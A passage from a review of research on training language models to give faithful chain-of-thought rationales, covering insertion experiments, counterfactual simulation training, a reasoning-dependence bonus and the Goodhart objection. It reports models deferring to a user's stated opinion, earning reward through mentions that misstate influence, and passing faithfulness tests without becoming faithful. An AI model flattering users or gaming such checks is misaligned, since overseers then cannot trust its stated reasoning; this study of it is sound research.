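Only Qwen3-8B with inserted opinions did as well on new tasks as on familiar ones. Training on one kind of insertion, opinions or random words, hardly helped with the other. Cheah and colleagues highlight Llama as an exception and suggest that it had learned an abstract rule linking influence to disclosure, but this has little support. They cite a correlation of 0.178 after training on random words and testing on opinions, but their results table gives 0.057 for that direction and 0.178 for the reverse.

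A much simpler rule, mentioning the opinion whenever the model's answer agrees with it, might explain the results with opinions. The inserted opinion always favoured a wrong answer that the model would seldom have chosen otherwise, so a model following this rule would usually be right about the opinion's influence. The rule works on any task because it uses only the question and the answer, which the model can see when it writes the explanation. No such rule is available for random words, and with them the training did not transfer.

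The program that detected mentions also made mistakes in both directions. After training, Qwen's explanation about the cyclist ended with "The colleague's answer of C is correct." This earned the reward, although it presents the colleague's view as something the model checked rather than something that swayed it. In another item, adding "robustly" to a claim about a tied bike changed Llama's answer. One version of the model gave the right reason, that the premise gave no information about the "strength or robustness of the tie", but received zero reward because the program didn't count "robustness" as a mention.

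Cheah and colleagues labeled which insertions were influential only once, before training. They acknowledge that these labels may go out of date as training changes the model's answers, and they didn't measure how much the answers or accuracy changed.

They also tried supervised training on a simpler task, a yes-or-no question about whether an insertion had changed the model's answer. The models got better at detecting this influence but still failed to mention the insertions in their explanations.

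### Rewarding rationales that help a simulator

In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) trained larger models, including OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-235B. These models write the rationale before the answer.

Each training item is a pair of questions. In the main experiments, the first contains a cue, such as a professor's opinion or a fake note marking the correct option, and the second is the same question without it. The model answers both. Another language model, the simulator, reads the first question along with the model's rationale and answer, then predicts the model's answer to the second. If the prediction is wrong, an untrained copy of the model rewrites the rationale to state the cue's influence explicitly. It has up to ten attempts to get the simulator to predict correctly.

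The rewritten response becomes a positive example (z⁺, y⁺) and the original a negative one (z⁻, y⁻). Leaving out a small constant, the loss is

−R log p(z⁺, y⁺|x) − λR log(1 − p(z⁻, y⁻|x))

Here λ is 0.4, and R gives more weight to examples where the rationale determined whether the simulator was right. The first term is joint supervision with a target chosen by a test instead of an annotator. The second term may have little effect if it applies to whole responses, as the formula implies. A 180-token response with an average probability of 0.8 per token has a total probability below 10⁻¹⁷, so the logarithm is nearly zero. This would fit Hase and Potts's observation that values of λ from 0.1 to 1 made little difference.

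One user asked whether it was wrong to eat a husband's last donut and added that they thought the answer was no. Before training, gpt-oss-120b called it a minor matter and answered no. After training, it first argued that eating the donut was wrong, then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and answered no. A reader can now tell that the model would have answered yes without the user's opinion.

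On SNLI, the simulator detected 12% of influenced answers before training and 87% afterwards, with false alarms on fewer than 3% of the others. Telling a model exactly how the test works helped much less. It raised Qwen3-235B's score on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, by 11 points, while training raised it by 36. The score is the square root of the one Xiong and colleagues use.

The simple rule of mentioning any cue that agrees with the answer can't explain the SNLI result, because following it would give a false-alarm rate of at least 20%. Hase and Potts's cues favour the correct option 20% of the time and the wrong one 80% of the time, so whatever the model's accuracy, at least 20% of the cues should agree with the answer it would have given anyway. Following the rule would cause a false alarm on each of these.

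The method worked much less well when the second question was a variation written by a language model, such as the same question about a different object. Simulator accuracy rose by only about two percentage points on SNLI and did not rise on MMLU. On two of the four datasets, predictions made without the rationale also improved, so the gain there came from more predictable answers rather than more informative rationales.

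### A bonus for using the reasoning

These three methods all train the model to disclose influences. Mendi and Bent tried instead to make decisions depend on the reasoning before them, which is causal faithfulness. They used reinforcement learning on the task of deciding when to speak, with the reward

r = c (1 + 0.3 d)

where c is one for a correct decision and zero otherwise, and d is one if cutting the reasoning short would have changed the decision. A correct decision therefore earned 1.3 if it depended on the complete reasoning, and 1 if it didn't.

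They again measured how much the decisions depended on the content of the reasoning by taking the rate at which decisions changed after neutral filler and subtracting the rate after truncation.

| Training | Results of separate runs | Average |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.126 | – |
| Reward for correct decisions | +0.046, −0.070, +0.110 | +0.029 |
| The same, with the bonus | +0.080, +0.110, +0.063 | +0.084 |

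Every run with the bonus ended below the untrained model. The average was 0.056 higher with the bonus than without it, but that is only about one standard error. Runs with the same reward but different random seeds differed by up to 0.18.

Mendi and Bent argue that the bonus rewarded the wrong kind of dependence. Because truncation also disrupts the format, the model could earn the bonus by depending on the presence of text in the reasoning block rather than on its content. Since truncation almost never turned a decision to speak into silence, the bonus was mostly available for correct silences and gave the model little incentive to base its decisions to speak on its reasoning.

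With the bonus, 47.4% of rationales gave the same kind of reason for speaking as the dataset, up from 37.8%. Agreement with the dataset is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness, though someone reading the rationales might have concluded that the bonus worked.

### The objection to training on the test

Mendi and Bent present their result as a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people optimise for it. This is the main objection to all these methods, because a model trained on a test of faithfulness may learn to pass it without becoming faithful. Its score would then no longer be a good measure of faithfulness.

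To check that a model has learned more than its training examples, researchers usually test it on something it didn't train on. Hase and Potts have the best evidence from such tests. After they trained gpt-oss-120b on six cues, it scored 81% on MMLU questions with six other cues. They also trained the smaller gpt-oss-20b on MMLU alone and tested it on other datasets. Its score rose from 0.55 to 0.90 on science questions, from 0.36 to 0.64 on moral judgments and from 0.25 to 0.72 on medical exams. Memorising particular cues or questions can't produce such gains.

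Other results suggest that the model learned something narrower than reporting whatever influences it. Hase and Potts trained Qwen3-235B on cues against an option, such as a note marking it as incorrect. The model learned the training examples perfectly, but its test score rose only from 53% to 57%, compared with 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an option. Training on cues also did not transfer to the varied questions, or vice versa. When Hase and Potts put the cue only in the second question, the model ended up guessing which cue to discuss.

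The model most likely learned to work out an answer without relying on any recommendation in the prompt, then state whether it is deferring to that recommendation. This habit is useful beyond a single test, but it may also change how the model reaches its answers. A model that writes that it will defer to the user may then answer "no" partly because it wrote that, so training could make the rationale accurate by changing the behaviour it describes. Researchers could check this by deleting the sentence about deferring and seeing whether the answer changes.

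Testing with new cues and datasets therefore only partly answers the objection, because the test keeps the same form. A stronger check would use a different kind of test from the one used in training. Mendi and Bent, for example, rewarded dependence on complete reasoning, then measured it with a filler control and found a failure that the reward had missed.

### Compared with masking

Masked-rationale training needs correct answers to train on and rationales to put in the context. Training for disclosure doesn't need correct answers, but it needs experiments on the model. Doi and colleagues had to run the model once for every word of every input, Cheah and colleagues needed questions with and without an insertion, and Hase and Potts needed a simulator and a model to rewrite rationales. These experiments needn't be expensive, since a small version of Hase and Potts's costs about six dollars.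 A developer could combine the two approaches by first training answers with the rationale masked, then running the experiments and training the rationales for disclosure. The experiments would have to follow the masked training because that training can change what influences the answers.

Masking can at best help causal faithfulness, while training for disclosure targets explanatory faithfulness. In the experiments of Doi and colleagues and of Cheah and colleagues, the explanation comes after the answer, so the answer can't depend on it. In Hase and Potts's method, the answer could depend on the explanation, but the loss doesn't require it to.

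Masking has an advantage when people want to use the rationale as independent evidence. If a model trained with its rationales masked mentions a hint, that training did not directly reward it for doing so. A model trained to disclose hints mentions them partly because it was trained to pass the test, so readers learn little when it passes the same test again.

Even so, trained rationales can be much more informative about the kinds of influence the training covered. Suppose that cues change 20% of a model's answers, and assume the detection rates from SNLI and a false alarm rate of 3%. When the simulator finds no sign of influence in a rationale, the chance that a cue changed the answer is 18% before training and about 3% after. But readers may place the same trust in a rationale that shows no sign of an influence the training didn't cover, such as a note arguing against an option.

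Developers can keep tests of faithfulness partly independent of training by reserving whole kinds of influence on the model's answers for testing. They could also use a control from Mayne and colleagues, who compared a model's own explanations with those of other models that had given the same answer. In models not trained for disclosure, the model's own explanations predicted its behaviour better, even when the other models were stronger. If training for disclosure removed that advantage, the rationales would contain only what another model could work out from the question and the answer.
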